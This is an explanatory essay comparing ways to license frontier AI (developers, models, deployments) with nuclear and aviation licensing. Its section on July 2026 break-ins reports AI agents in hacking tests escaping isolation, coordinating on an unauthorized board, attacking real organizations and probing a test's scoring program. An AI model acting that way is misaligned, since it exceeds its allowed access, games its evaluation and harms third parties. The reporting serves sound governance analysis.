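# Licensing the developer, the model, or the deployment of frontier AI

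## What a license for frontier AI could attach to

Frontier AI licensing is a proposed form of regulation that would require companies to get a government's permission before building or releasing the most capable AI models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The idea drew wide attention in May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. Researchers, advocacy groups and other AI companies have since published their own proposals, which differ on what to license. Some would license the company, others each model, and others particular ways of offering a model to the public. Several would combine these.

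What a license attaches to matters because developers keep changing their models after release, and anyone who holds a model's files can easily copy them. A license written for a company's model in March may, by June, cover a version that nobody runs any more and miss a hundred copies in use.

### What a license is

A license is official permission without which an activity is unlawful. The government grants it on conditions and can withdraw it. (This differs from a software license, which sets the private terms on which an owner lets others use a program.) In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), traces licensing to a 1217 revision of Magna Carta, which required a license to transfer crown lands, and to the Ale Houses Act of 1552, with which Parliament meant to control "abuses and disorders" in pubs.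 On Wheeler's account, a license keeps anyone without one out of the business. It also places obligations on its holder, and publicans bore some responsibility for how their customers behaved. That responsibility carries over to AI rather well, since much of the harm that people fear from a model would come from its users.

Licensing makes an activity illegal without prior approval, and the applicant has to show why approval should be given. Several milder tools resemble it. Registration requires a company to tell the government who it is and what it is doing, but not to wait for approval. Disclosure duties require it to report facts about its models. An audit checks its conduct against a standard, and liability makes it pay for harm after the harm occurs. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google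 DeepMind and Microsoft, contrasts licensing with penalties after the fact and treats it as the more preventive approach. A regulator can also have the power to bar people from an activity that doesn't require a license. The paper notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission can bar a person from serving as a director of a publicly traded company, although nobody needs a license to become one.

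By that standard, the "voluntary framework" for frontier models that the Trump administration reportedly finalized in August 2026 is not a license. The export controls that, according to the Center for American Progress, forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access in June 2026 come closer to one.

Writers on the subject do not always distinguish between these tools. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes a licensing system as one in which developers "register with a government body" that then requires certain practices of them. That description alone fits registration with added rules. Smith also makes licenses conditional on safety testing, so he clearly means that they can be refused, but it takes some reading to find out who can refuse what, and when.

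### Trigger, object and evidence

A licensing scheme has to specify what brings someone under it (the trigger), what the license attaches to (the license object), and what the applicant must show. Proposals often specify only one of the three.

People most often confuse the trigger with the object. A popular trigger is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Crossing a compute threshold need not lead to a license. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes the thresholds that the United States and the European Union adopted, which triggered reporting, capability evaluations and incident monitoring. Where a threshold does lead to a license, the license might still apply to either the company or the model. The trigger can also be a fact about the company, such as its yearly spending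 on AI research, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed for what it calls entity-based regulation.

*Governing AI* (2023), a Microsoft policy blueprint published under the name of the company's president, Brad Smith, recommends using compute as the trigger for a license at first, then moving to capabilities "in short order." The blueprint acknowledges that compute is easy to measure but that any fixed threshold will become outdated, because better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with less compute. Microsoft would prefer a threshold based on dangerous capabilities, but in 2023 nobody had worked out how to define one.

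The evidence for a license can concern the organization (how well it guards its models against theft, whether it keeps a register of safety incidents), the model (how it performs on tests for dangerous abilities) or the arrangements for use (who gets access, who monitors what they do with it). The evidence usually concerns the same thing the license covers, but Smith shows that it need not. A government could require a license only for deployment and still refuse it unless the developer proved that it had trained the model safely and securely. That saves a layer of paperwork, but the regulator sees the application only after training is over, and if the computers were insecure, a foreign government may already have the model.

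### From data center to updates

Developing a frontier model starts with hardware. Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI with more than 10,000 specialized processors in a data center west of Des Moines, Iowa, and OpenAI's staff in San Francisco used the facility to develop GPT-4. So even before training starts, there may be two companies in two states that a government could license.

The next step is training, which uses vast quantities of data to adjust the random numbers in a new model until it can write software or pass a bar exam. The resulting numbers are called the model's weights, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of creating the most advanced models of 2023 in the tens of millions of dollars and note that running one costs vastly less, so far more people could misuse a frontier model than could build one.

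A period of internal use follows, and regulators can easily overlook it. Employees work with the model and paid testers probe it, while the public may not know it exists. Some models never leave this stage because the company wants them for its own research and sells only the results.

If the developer releases the model, it can either host it or publish the weights. Hosting keeps the weights on servers that the developer or its cloud provider controls, and customers send requests through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software use the model). If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight. Anyone can then download, run and modify it, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies.

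AI systems keep changing after release, and many of the changes come from outside the company. AI companies often let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further to alter its behavior or abilities. Other changes don't affect the model's weights. The software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions is called its scaffold, and a better scaffold makes a more capable system out of the same model. Anderljung and colleagues cite a case in which a few simple tools, such as a calculator and a search engine, made a model perform much better than it did without them. Users have also found that telling a model to reason step by step can improve its answers. A licensing scheme therefore needs a change rule that sets out which changes a license holder may make alone and which need new permission. A rule that covers only changes to the weights will miss some of the changes that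 matter.

### What the early proposals would license

In his testimony of May 16, 2023, which Brookings quotes, Altman asked for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. This left open what would be licensed, since an "effort" might be a company, a training run or a product. Microsoft endorsed the call nine days later and took it to mean a licensing regime for a small class of highly capable models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a bipartisan framework the same year, which Smith summarizes as calling for a licensing regime for advanced AI models. Smith himself writes of licensing models "and their developers" together.

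A "license" for frontier AI can refer to at least three kinds of permission. A developer license permits a company to develop frontier models, based on its organization and procedures. The regulator would examine, among other things, the company's safety management system, meaning its documented procedures for finding hazards, controlling risks, checking the controls and correcting failures. The company could then build several models under one license. A model approval permits the training or release of one identified model, based on evidence about that model. A deployment permit allows someone to offer or use a model in a stated way, for stated users, with stated safeguards. A company might get a permit to offer a model to vetted laboratories but be refused one for the general public.

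Anderljung and colleagues give the most careful account from 2023. Their first option is a license to deploy a new frontier model widely, which the developer would keep only while it complied with safety standards. They compare it to drug regulation, where a company may sell a drug only after proper testing. In the terms above, this is mostly a model approval, but it is also partly a deployment permit wherever the standards require specific safeguards for a particular release.

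They doubt that this would be enough if models became capable of large-scale harm, because thieves can take a model before it is deployed, internal use and small trials blur the line between development and deployment, and a deployment license doesn't cover a model that the company keeps to itself. They therefore suggest a development license as a possible complement, with conditions such as protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. They admit that approval at this stage is less common, but it has precedents. US law requires a special certificate for experimental aircraft, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register, pass security checks and submit to inspection.

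A development license in this sense could cover either the developer or its individual training runs. According to a footnote in the white paper, a government could license "either the activity or the entity" at both stages. Licensing the activity might mean requiring permission for every large training run, while licensing the entity might mean granting permission once and then inspecting. These regimes would be very different for developers, but the phrase "license frontier AI development" could describe either.

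In the white paper, Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. They worried that imposing it on the systems of 2023 would burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also feared that it would favor incumbents, and suggested subsidies to help smaller organizations pay for compliance.

### Combining the licenses

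A government could license more than one object. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a license for its high-performance data centers, approving them for training models. OpenAI would need a second license to train a frontier model in one of them and a third to deploy the finished model to customers. The regulator could set separate conditions for each license. Smith also describes a single license that the developer obtains before starting and keeps by meeting requirements throughout training and deployment. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* uses three categories much like those in the three-license design: the hardware for making frontier systems, their creation, and their dissemination.

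Microsoft's blueprint links the permissions more closely. It would require licenses to develop or deploy highly capable models and further licenses to operate the data centers where those models run, and it would allow deployment only "for permitted uses in a licensed AI data center." Developers would have to give notice of large training runs, assess risks, test models before release and monitor them afterwards. Data-center operators would have to meet physical and digital security standards and, in sensitive cases, know which customers were using the model. These rules would cover Microsoft's own data-center business, and an established operator can probably meet such standards more easily than a new one.

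The first phase of *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the advocacy group ControlAI, aims to prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence for 20 years, partly through strict licensing. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated brief for US policymakers, sets out a three-tier licensing system.

| License | Who needs it | What the regulator requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers who aim to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Detailed plans for managing risk in the intended use, with shutdown procedures |
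| Compute | Cloud providers and data centers that operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Hardware tracking and checks on who the customers are |
| Application | Developers who build applications on a licensed model | A declaration of the purposes and sectors of use |

A data center exactly at the compute threshold would have to run continuously for 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to perform 10²⁵ operations. The compute license therefore covers operators who could hardly train a licensable model by themselves, which would at least make it harder for a developer to split one large training run among several small sites.

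The training license is more ambiguous. The brief lists "licensing frontier AI developers" among the regulator's tasks, but a model's size triggers the requirement and the applicant must submit plans for that model's intended use, so it looks like a model approval labeled as a developer license. The application license is a deployment permit with a rule for changes. The regulator would automatically approve a submission substantially similar to an existing license if it brought no significant gain in capability, though somebody would still have to decide what counts as significant.

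### Updates and copies

In the Brookings essay, Wheeler argues that licensing fails when models are freely available. While he was at the FCC, the agency shut down a pirate radio station run from a Brooklyn attic with a laptop and an ordinary transmitter, and he expects open models to make "pirate AI" just as easy. Pirate radio may even be easier to police, because the FCC can trace its signals, while a model on a private server broadcasts nothing. But Wheeler had in mind smaller and less powerful models, most of which a frontier license would not cover. His objection is stronger when the model in circulation is at or near the frontier.

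Whatever a license attaches to, it should therefore still describe something real after the model is updated and still bind someone after the model is copied.

A case that Anderljung and colleagues recount shows how the answers can come apart. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model, LLaMA, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within a week people had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. In March a team at Stanford University fine-tuned LLaMA, for less than $600, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT, and named the result Alpaca. (It fell short of the larger model, as later research suggests.)

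Suppose that Meta had needed a license for LLaMA. A deployment permit limited to approved researchers would have matched who had the model for only about a week, before other people got copies. A model approval would have rested on tests of LLaMA, which would not have covered Alpaca, the modified version made by a Stanford team. A developer license would still have applied to Meta, but not to the Stanford team or the other people with copies. The team later took Alpaca offline over concerns about cost and safety, but the code and instructions for recreating it stayed public.

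## How nuclear and aviation law divide licenses among designs, plants, companies and people

Like LLaMA, a reactor or an airliner passes through many hands, so nuclear and aviation regulators issue several licenses for one machine. Designers, manufacturers, operating companies and individual employees hold separate licenses based on different evidence. Different rules also apply to each license when somebody builds a second machine or sells the first.

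### One reactor, several permissions

Southern Nuclear, a utility company, runs two AP1000 reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The AP1000 is a standard design by Westinghouse, which can sell the same reactor to other utilities. Before the two units could run, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to separately approve the design, the plant and the people in the control room.

*Standard Design Certifications*, in the eCFR (the continuously updated online edition of federal regulations), lets anyone ask the NRC to certify an essentially complete plant design, with or without a site. The applicant submits a safety analysis, a probabilistic risk assessment (an estimate of how likely various accidents are), and a list of inspections and tests for checking later that a real plant matches the design. One required calculation assumes that radioactive material has escaped from the core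 into the containment building. It must show that a person at the boundary of the exclusion area, the zone around the reactor that its operator controls, would receive a dose of no more than 25 rem in any two hours. Weather and surroundings affect that dose, so a designer without a site has to assume them. The NRC writes these assumptions into the certification as "site parameters," which a utility can compare with the place where it wants to build.

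Even design certification requires some evidence about the company. The NRC must find that the applicant is technically qualified and has put its quality assurance program into practice. After public comment, it issues the certification as a federal rule, which now lasts 40 years. Other plants can use the design during that time without repeating the review. But under the NRC's *Relationship to other subparts* (2007), the company that obtained the certification must supply the design unless someone shows that another supplier is qualified.

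Even with a certified design, a utility needs a license to build a plant at a particular site. Vogtle's two older reactors took the two-step route of Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, which requires a construction permit and later an operating license. Its newer AP1000s took the one-step route of Part 52, under which the NRC issues a combined license before construction, and so before the company spends billions on building. The NRC can decide that early because the design is already fixed and inspectors can check the finished plant against it.

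The license also names a company, which must show that it has the skill and money to run the plant. This matters most when the plant changes hands. Under the eCFR's *Transfer of licenses*, nobody may transfer a reactor license, directly or indirectly, unless the NRC consents in writing. "Indirectly" covers a change in who controls the license holder, so a corporate takeover can need consent even if the name on the license stays the same. The new holder must supply as much information about its qualifications as a first-time applicant would. According to an older NRC fact sheet, the NRC compares the buyer's sources of revenue with five years of projected operating costs, unless the buyer is an electric utility. The NRC also checks for money to dismantle the plant and for foreign control of safety-related work. It reviews the new owner even if the reactor hasn't changed, because the original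 license depended partly on the owner being able to afford repairs.

Some companies want to build small reactors in factories and ship them. A manufacturing license lets them make the reactor but not install or run it. Under *Relationship to other subparts*, a section of the NRC's rules on manufacturing, they may ship the reactor only to a site that has its own construction permit or combined license.

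The people at the controls need personal licenses under Part 55. The eCFR defines "controls" as the apparatus that directly affects a reactor's reactivity or power level, so most of a plant's employees don't need a license. The eCFR's *Conditions of licenses* restricts each operator to the facility and controls that the license specifies. To stay active, an operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before resuming the job. Operators also retrain regularly and have a medical examination every two years.

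### What Part 53 changes

Parts 50 and 52 largely suit big water-cooled reactors and fit many newer designs poorly, according to the law firm Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). In 2019, Congress told the NRC to write an alternative. The result, Part 53, is optional and took effect on April 29, 2026, as Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026) reports.

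Part 53 keeps most of the existing division of licenses. The eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) still provides for design certifications, manufacturing licenses, construction permits, operating licenses and combined licenses, and it defines an individual's license separately from a facility's. The main change is to how some operators are licensed. At an ordinary plant, operators still take an NRC-approved examination, and their licenses last six years or until they leave the job. But some new reactors are expected to stay safe without human action. If a company proves to the NRC that its reactor will do so, and that no credible human error could disable the safety features, its operators no longer apply for individual licenses. Instead, the regulation grants a "general license" to anyone who holds a job at the controls.

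This comes close to abolishing the individual license, but the law still relies on particular people. The plant must train and examine its general licensees and report their names to the NRC every year, and the NRC can suspend any of them. General licensees must also be able to shut the reactor down immediately. In an emergency, a company may depart from the terms of its own license if nothing else would protect the public in time, but while the plant is operating, a senior operator or general licensee at the plant must approve the departure first.

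These details may change. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the NRC issued Part 53 during a "wholesale revision" of its regulations that an executive order had required.

### The British site license

British nuclear licensing focuses more on the company. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, only a corporate body can hold a nuclear site license, and it cannot transfer the license, so a new operator has to apply for its own. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to each license. Many require the company to make and follow adequate arrangements for matters such as maintenance and emergencies, but leave the details to the company.

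Several conditions require the company to train its staff, allow only suitably qualified and experienced people to do work that could affect safety, and appoint "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise operations. ONR does not examine and license these people individually, although it can notify the company that someone is unfit for the role. Under another condition, the company must keep enough money and staff to run the site safely and must control any reorganization that might affect safety. Before merging two engineering teams, for example, it might have to assess the effect and, if the change were serious enough, send the assessment to ONR.

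The British license is the closest nuclear counterpart to a developer license for AI. It gives one organization continuing responsibility for equipment, procedures and people, all of which the organization can change within limits. The regulator doesn't have to examine every operator, but the system relies heavily on the company to judge its own staff well.

### One airliner, several certificates

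The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes a Boeing 787 through a comparable sequence. Part 21 of the aviation regulations, in the eCFR, covers the design, the factory and each aircraft separately.

Boeing holds the type certificate, which approves the design together with its operating limits. To get one, an applicant submits drawings, specifications and details of materials and processes, and flies test aircraft to show that they are reliable. Testing takes at least 300 hours if the aircraft uses a new type of turbine engine, and at least 150 hours otherwise. The design file must also contain any other data needed to judge later aircraft of the same type by comparison. This comparison lets the FAA rely on one set of tests for a thousand airplanes.

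That works only if every airplane matches the drawings, so Boeing also needs a production certificate. To get one, it must show that its quality system has procedures for controlling suppliers, calibrating instruments, keeping faulty parts off the aircraft and making scrapped parts unusable. The company must name a manager with authority over all production, and most certificate holders must also run a safety management system. The FAA lists every model the holder may build and must approve in advance any plan to move the factory.

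In return, each new 787 qualifies for its own airworthiness certificate "without further showing," although the FAA may still inspect it. A manufacturer with only a type certificate must provide a statement of conformity for each aircraft, and the FAA inspects the aircraft before certifying it. The production certificate thus lets the FAA examine the manufacturer instead of every aircraft.

An airworthiness certificate covers a single aircraft and passes to the buyer in a sale. It remains in effect while the aircraft is registered in the US and the owner keeps up the required maintenance. Boeing could sell the 787's type certificate to another American company, or license the design to it, after notifying the FAA in writing. But it could not transfer the production certificate, so the other company would have to set up its own factory and quality system and apply for its own production certificate.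 This difference seems sensible because the drawings stay the same under a new owner, but a quality system may not, since it consists largely of people and their habits.

To sell seats on an airworthy 787, United Airlines also needs an operating certificate, with specifications that cover the aircraft it may use and the kinds of flying it may do. Its pilots hold personal certificates, and the captain needs a rating for that type of aircraft. Mechanics hold certificates too. A used aircraft must be inspected and found airworthy before the FAA gives it a new airworthiness certificate, and a certificated mechanic can do that inspection.

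A pilot with a 787 rating can use it at another airline, subject to the new employer's training, whereas a reactor operator's license is valid only at the plants listed on it. The likely reason is that personal licenses are more portable when machines are more standardized, and 787s are nearly identical, while most older American reactors differ from one another.

Aviation law also allows aircraft to be approved for limited purposes. An aircraft in the "restricted" category can get a type certificate for special purposes such as crop spraying, cloud seeding or towing banners, if it is safe within the limits the FAA sets for that use. Aircraft for research and development can fly on an experimental certificate, which normally lasts three years.

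The table sets these licenses beside their nearest counterparts in AI, some of which are not very near.

| License | Holder | Evidence required | If someone duplicates, moves or sells the thing | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor design certification | Designer | Safety analysis of the design; designer's technical qualifications | Further plants can use it; the original designer normally supplies it | Model approval |
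| Construction permit and operating license, or combined license | Company that will build or run the plant | Safety of the plant at its site; company's skills and finances | A new plant or site needs its own license; a new holder needs NRC consent | Permits for training and deployment, or a data-center license |
| Reactor operator license (US) | Individual | Training, examination, medical fitness | Covers only the facilities named; nobody can transfer it | License for staff who control training or safeguards |
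| Nuclear site license (UK) | Operating company | Arrangements for safety, staffing and competence | A new operator or site needs a new license | Developer license |
| Type certificate | Aircraft designer | Design data, ground tests and flight tests | Covers every aircraft that matches; the holder can sell or license it after notice | Model approval |
| Production certificate | Manufacturer | Quality system | Covers listed models; a factory move needs approval; nobody can transfer it | None obvious |
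| Airworthiness certificate | Owner of the aircraft | Match with the approved design; safe condition | Each copy needs one; it passes to the buyer | Approval of each running copy |
| Airline operating certificate | Airline | Ability to run flights safely | Extra aircraft need authorization; the buyer of an aircraft needs its own certificate to run an airline | Deployment permit |
| Pilot or mechanic certificate | Individual | Training or experience, and tests | Stays with the person when aircraft change hands | License for individual staff or users |

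### Where the comparison with AI holds

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use the FAA and the NRC as templates for government approval of training an AI model, releasing its weights and offering it through an API. They acknowledge that language models serve quite different purposes from airliners. They want to borrow two features of nuclear licensing: separate approval for construction and operation, and built-in accident prevention. For AI, accident prevention would include keeping systems off outside networks and stopping anyone from smuggling out the weights.

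A model can be dangerous before anyone deploys it, which is why Anderljung and colleagues suggested a development license as well as one for deployment. Training is a bit like building a reactor, and deployment like operating it, but an unfinished reactor normally has no fuel in it and can't melt down.

The combined license suits frontier AI less well. The NRC must reach a final conclusion on all the safety questions about a design before certifying it, and it has the engineering data to do so, as well as numerical standards such as the 25 rem dose limit. AI developers cannot reliably predict everything a model will be able to do before they train it, and they learn a good deal by testing it afterwards. A single approval for training and deployment would therefore rest mainly on the developer's plans, while separate approvals would at least let the regulator examine the trained model before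 deployment.

Administrative procedure may also be too slow for AI, as Mark and Scher themselves warn. The NRC certifies a design through rulemaking, and the FAA keeps even an application to change an airliner's design open for five years. A long review is worthwhile for a certification that lasts 40 years, but not for a model that its developer will replace within a year or so. That is an argument for a faster procedure, and perhaps for doing more of the checking under a license that outlasts any one model, as the British site license outlasts changes to the equipment on the site.

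Site parameters are easier to adapt to AI. The NRC certifies a reactor design for an assumed site, and the utility must then show that its actual site fits. A regulator could similarly approve a model for an assumed kind of deployment, such as one on secure servers with identity checks for users and monitoring for attempts to make weapons. A company that met those assumptions would need only a short review for its deployment permit, while one that wanted to drop the identity checks would have to submit new evidence. The regulator would not have to repeat the whole model review for each deployment. But someone would have to decide which assumptions matter, and that is much less settled for AI than for reactors, where they include wind speeds and distance to the nearest town.

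### One company in several roles

Westinghouse designs reactors and Southern Nuclear runs them. A company like OpenAI designs and trains its models and also operates them for customers, often in another company's data center. One could conclude that a single license would be enough, since the same company would hold all the others.

Boeing holds both the type certificate for the 787's design and the production certificate for building it. The FAA keeps the two separate because a good design is little evidence of a well-run factory. Similarly, an AI company could test its models well but guard its servers badly. Separate licenses would let the regulator address the poor server security without reassessing whether the model is safe.

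A company that fills every role also has no outside customer to check its work. An airline that buys a 787 has its own engineers and reputation to protect, so it has reasons to complain about a defect before an accident. When a lab's training team hands a model to its product team, both answer to the same chief executive. However, a single company can share information about faults faster. Aviation law requires manufacturers to have procedures for reporting problems in service to whoever holds the design, while a lab that hosts its own model can see many such problems directly. Separate licenses alone would not create an outside customer, so the regulator would have to do more of the checking or require the lab to pay an outsider to do it.

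Licensing individuals may make sense for frontier AI too. The early AI proposals would license companies, models and data centers. Nuclear law also licenses the people who can directly change what the reactor does. The few people at an AI lab who can start a large training run, export the weights or switch off the safeguards have similar control. Under Part 53, the NRC relaxes individual licensing only where a company proves that safety doesn't depend on what the operators do. No AI developer could currently meet that test for the people with access to its weights. But the British system shows that a government can hold the company responsible for such people without examining them itself. That may be enough for a small group in a fast-moving company, provided that someone in the group has clear authority to stop a run or take a model offline.

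Licensing ordinary users is less plausible, because a person who asks a chatbot for help with a letter resembles a passenger more than a pilot. A company that gives the model tools and lets it act for thousands of customers is more like an airline, and a deployment permit would suit it better than licensing each employee who types instructions.

### No factory needed

Production certification has no obvious counterpart for AI models, because the approved "design" would have to be the weights themselves, and manufacturing would then mean copying a file. Approving only the recipe (the data, code and training settings) and treating training as the manufacturing would not be enough. The same recipe gives different weights when started from different random numbers, and nobody should assume without testing that two such models share every dangerous ability. With copied weights, anyone can confirm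 that the copy is exact by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from the files. Most of the FAA's requirements on suppliers, instruments and faulty parts address variation between physical copies, which exact copies of a file don't have.

A few of the functions still apply to AI. Someone still has to check that customers get the model the regulator approved, since a company might compress it to save money or send some requests to another version. Rules about where a company may store the weights are also roughly parallel to the FAA's control over factory locations. An AI regulator could make both conditions of a developer license or a deployment permit, without a separate certificate.

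The airworthiness certificate translates no better to AI, because it suits a machine that has a serial number and wears out in its own way over decades. A hosting company may start and stop thousands of identical copies of a model in a day, and a government could hardly certify each one. Copies do differ when customers add different tools, instructions or fine-tuning, but the regulator would then want to examine that setup, which a deployment permit would cover.

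Aviation law has the advantage that aircraft are hard to copy. A thief with a complete set of drawings for the 787 would still need a factory, suppliers and several years, so the production certificate applies to a small number of large, visible companies. Anyone with a model's weights can copy them as quickly as they can transfer a file. Regulating hardware could partly substitute for regulating factories, because serving a frontier model to millions of people takes a data center. That would help against harms that need a great many copies, such as large-scale fraud, but much less if one copy, running for a week, can show somebody how to make a weapon.

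When a developer publishes a model's weights, it remains the designer, but each person who downloads the model can become its manufacturer and operator. When roles are split this way in aviation or nuclear power, the law requires more parties to hold licenses. A company that licenses Boeing's design needs its own production certificate, and Boeing must give the FAA that company's name beforehand. A company that makes a major change to somebody else's aircraft design needs a supplemental type certificate, which is roughly what the Stanford team would have needed for Alpaca. A factory-built reactor can be delivered only to a licensed site.

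All of these rules depend on knowing who the recipient is. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer may never learn who did. Microsoft's proposal to confine highly capable models to licensed data centers is close to the nuclear shipping rule, and it would make open-weight release of those models unlawful. To permit such releases, a government would have to give up licensing each recipient and decide before publication whether the model was safe enough for anyone to run and modify.

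## Licensing the company that develops frontier models

A developer license would make the company that trains a frontier model answerable, much as the British site license does for a nuclear operator. Few companies can afford frontier development, and those that can have offices, bank accounts and directors. A government can therefore find them, even though it may never find everyone who downloads their models.

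Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest case for building regulation around the company in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, the Carnegie Endowment paper that proposed research spending as a trigger. They count only five to ten American companies at the frontier. Their sample clause covers any person or organization that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only work on general-purpose models counts, so a company could spend more than $1 billion on facial recognition research without being covered. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and they would also consider counting only spending on computing power.

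Their paper recommends that the law use facts about a company to decide whether to cover it, and then look at everything risky the company does. They do not propose a license, and they leave the duties open, partly because the two of them might disagree. The mildest rules would require a covered company to disclose its tests and any dangerous abilities it discovers. Stricter rules might require it to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board. The strictest option they describe is oversight like that of nuclear plants, with operating licenses, constant inspection and security clearances for staff.

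A developer license belongs near that strict end, and its trigger would need to cover planned spending, as their sample clause does. A trigger based only on past spending would apply to a company after it had already done what it needed a license for. Even with planned spending covered, a company could plan to spend $990 million and then go over budget.

### What training compute misses

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer spending as a trigger because training compute had recently worked poorly as one. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of compute costing at least $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill in September. That same month OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Although o1-mini could beat many frontier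 models at mathematics and coding, it would almost certainly have stayed below the bill's threshold.

The o1 models also gave better answers when they had more time to process a question. Some of their ability therefore came from computing power used while answering, which a threshold based on training compute doesn't include. Nearly all the other leading developers soon adopted the method.

Training compute is also hard to add up. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the compute used to generate artificial training data, or count a failed run twice if it restarted from a saved copy. If a regulated model produces a more efficient design for a smaller model, someone has to decide whether the smaller model is regulated too. If two states answered these questions differently, the same model could be regulated in one and not in the other. Companies would also have a reason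 to keep their training compute just below the threshold.

If the law instead applied once a model showed a dangerous ability, a developer that looked for such abilities might bring itself under regulation by finding one, while a competitor that looked less hard stayed unregulated. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive not to look perverse, and it's hard to disagree, because the public depends largely on developers to find out what their models can do.

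Spending is also only a proxy, since a company can waste a billion dollars on a harmless failure. But a company-wide spending trigger does deal with o1-mini, because it would have covered OpenAI whatever the size of its next model. The list of companies that can spend a billion dollars a year also changes more slowly than the list of leading models. Rules triggered by models have to define when an altered model counts as a new one, a task Ball and Ramakrishnan hope to avoid.

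### Dangers that belong to no single model

Rules about how an AI company handles its models would not address some of the company's risks, even if it tested every model perfectly. A foreign government might steal an algorithmic secret, such as an unpublished training method, and use it to build its own powerful model. An insider might sabotage the systems the company relies on for safety, or managers might quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to watch for such threats.

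Internal use poses a related problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on financial markets without selling it to anyone. How dangerous that is depends partly on the staff, strategies and other software involved. They also describe a company with two models. One is a capable autonomous agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and the other is weaker but has that knowledge. Each might pass a test alone, but the danger would come from letting them work together.

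For these reasons, they compare AI companies to banks, which regulators supervise as institutions, rather than to drug makers, which need approval for each drug. A lapse in a bank's procedures can quickly make a sound product risky, but what a drug maker does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous.

The comparison works well for a model that the developer hosts, because the developer has to keep its safeguards running every day. It works less well for an open-weight model, which is more like the pill, because the decision that mattered was the one to publish the weights.

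### The break-ins of July 2026

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that rules about use would come too late, because a model's dangerous tendencies are likely to form during training. Two disclosures in July 2026 tested part of that argument.

On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. The agents were taking part in a test of hacking ability. The attack ran from July 11 to July 13, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and coverage in Fortune. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000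 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

Anthropic made its own disclosure on July 30, saying that Claude models had breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used internally, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). The tests went back to April, and Anthropic had set them up wrongly, so models that should have attacked practice targets reached real ones. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

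These cases support the claim that a model can do harm without any customer using it. A permit required only for public release would not have covered the tests. OpenAI's case is the clearer one, because companies keep testing models after release and some of Anthropic's tests may have involved a model already on sale.

The cases provide less evidence about training. Preventing them did not require catching the models forming bad intentions during a training run. Models with real hacking skills were kept in environments with security gaps, and the company was responsible for securing those environments. Had the same models been properly isolated, they would not have broken into anything that mattered. This suggests examining the company's procedures, as Ball and Ramakrishnan want, though their argument for doing so is somewhat different.

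Requiring approval of the model before testing began could also have covered these tests, but the regulator would have had to approve a model that nobody had yet tested for hacking ability. And if approval for release depends on more hacking tests, companies will run more of them, creating more chances for a model to escape. A containment rule has to be in place before testing, and it fits most naturally in a license for the company that runs the tests.

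Still, a developer license might not have prevented the break-ins. Both companies had safety teams, and an inspector might have found their procedures sound and missed the misconfigured test.

### A charter for every AI company

The proposal closest to a true developer license comes from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State. Her National AI Charter Act would make it illegal to operate as an AI company without a federal charter, and every charter would need reapproval after ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the framework she released on October 1. As of November 28, there was still no bill.

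The $1 billion threshold in this proposal serves a different purpose from the one in Ball and Ramakrishnan's. It is based on a company's value and determines who grants the charter. Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, while a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones, so no company would be exempt for being small. The framework doesn't define an "AI company", so a startup that builds a scheduling app on another company's model can't tell whether it needs a charter.

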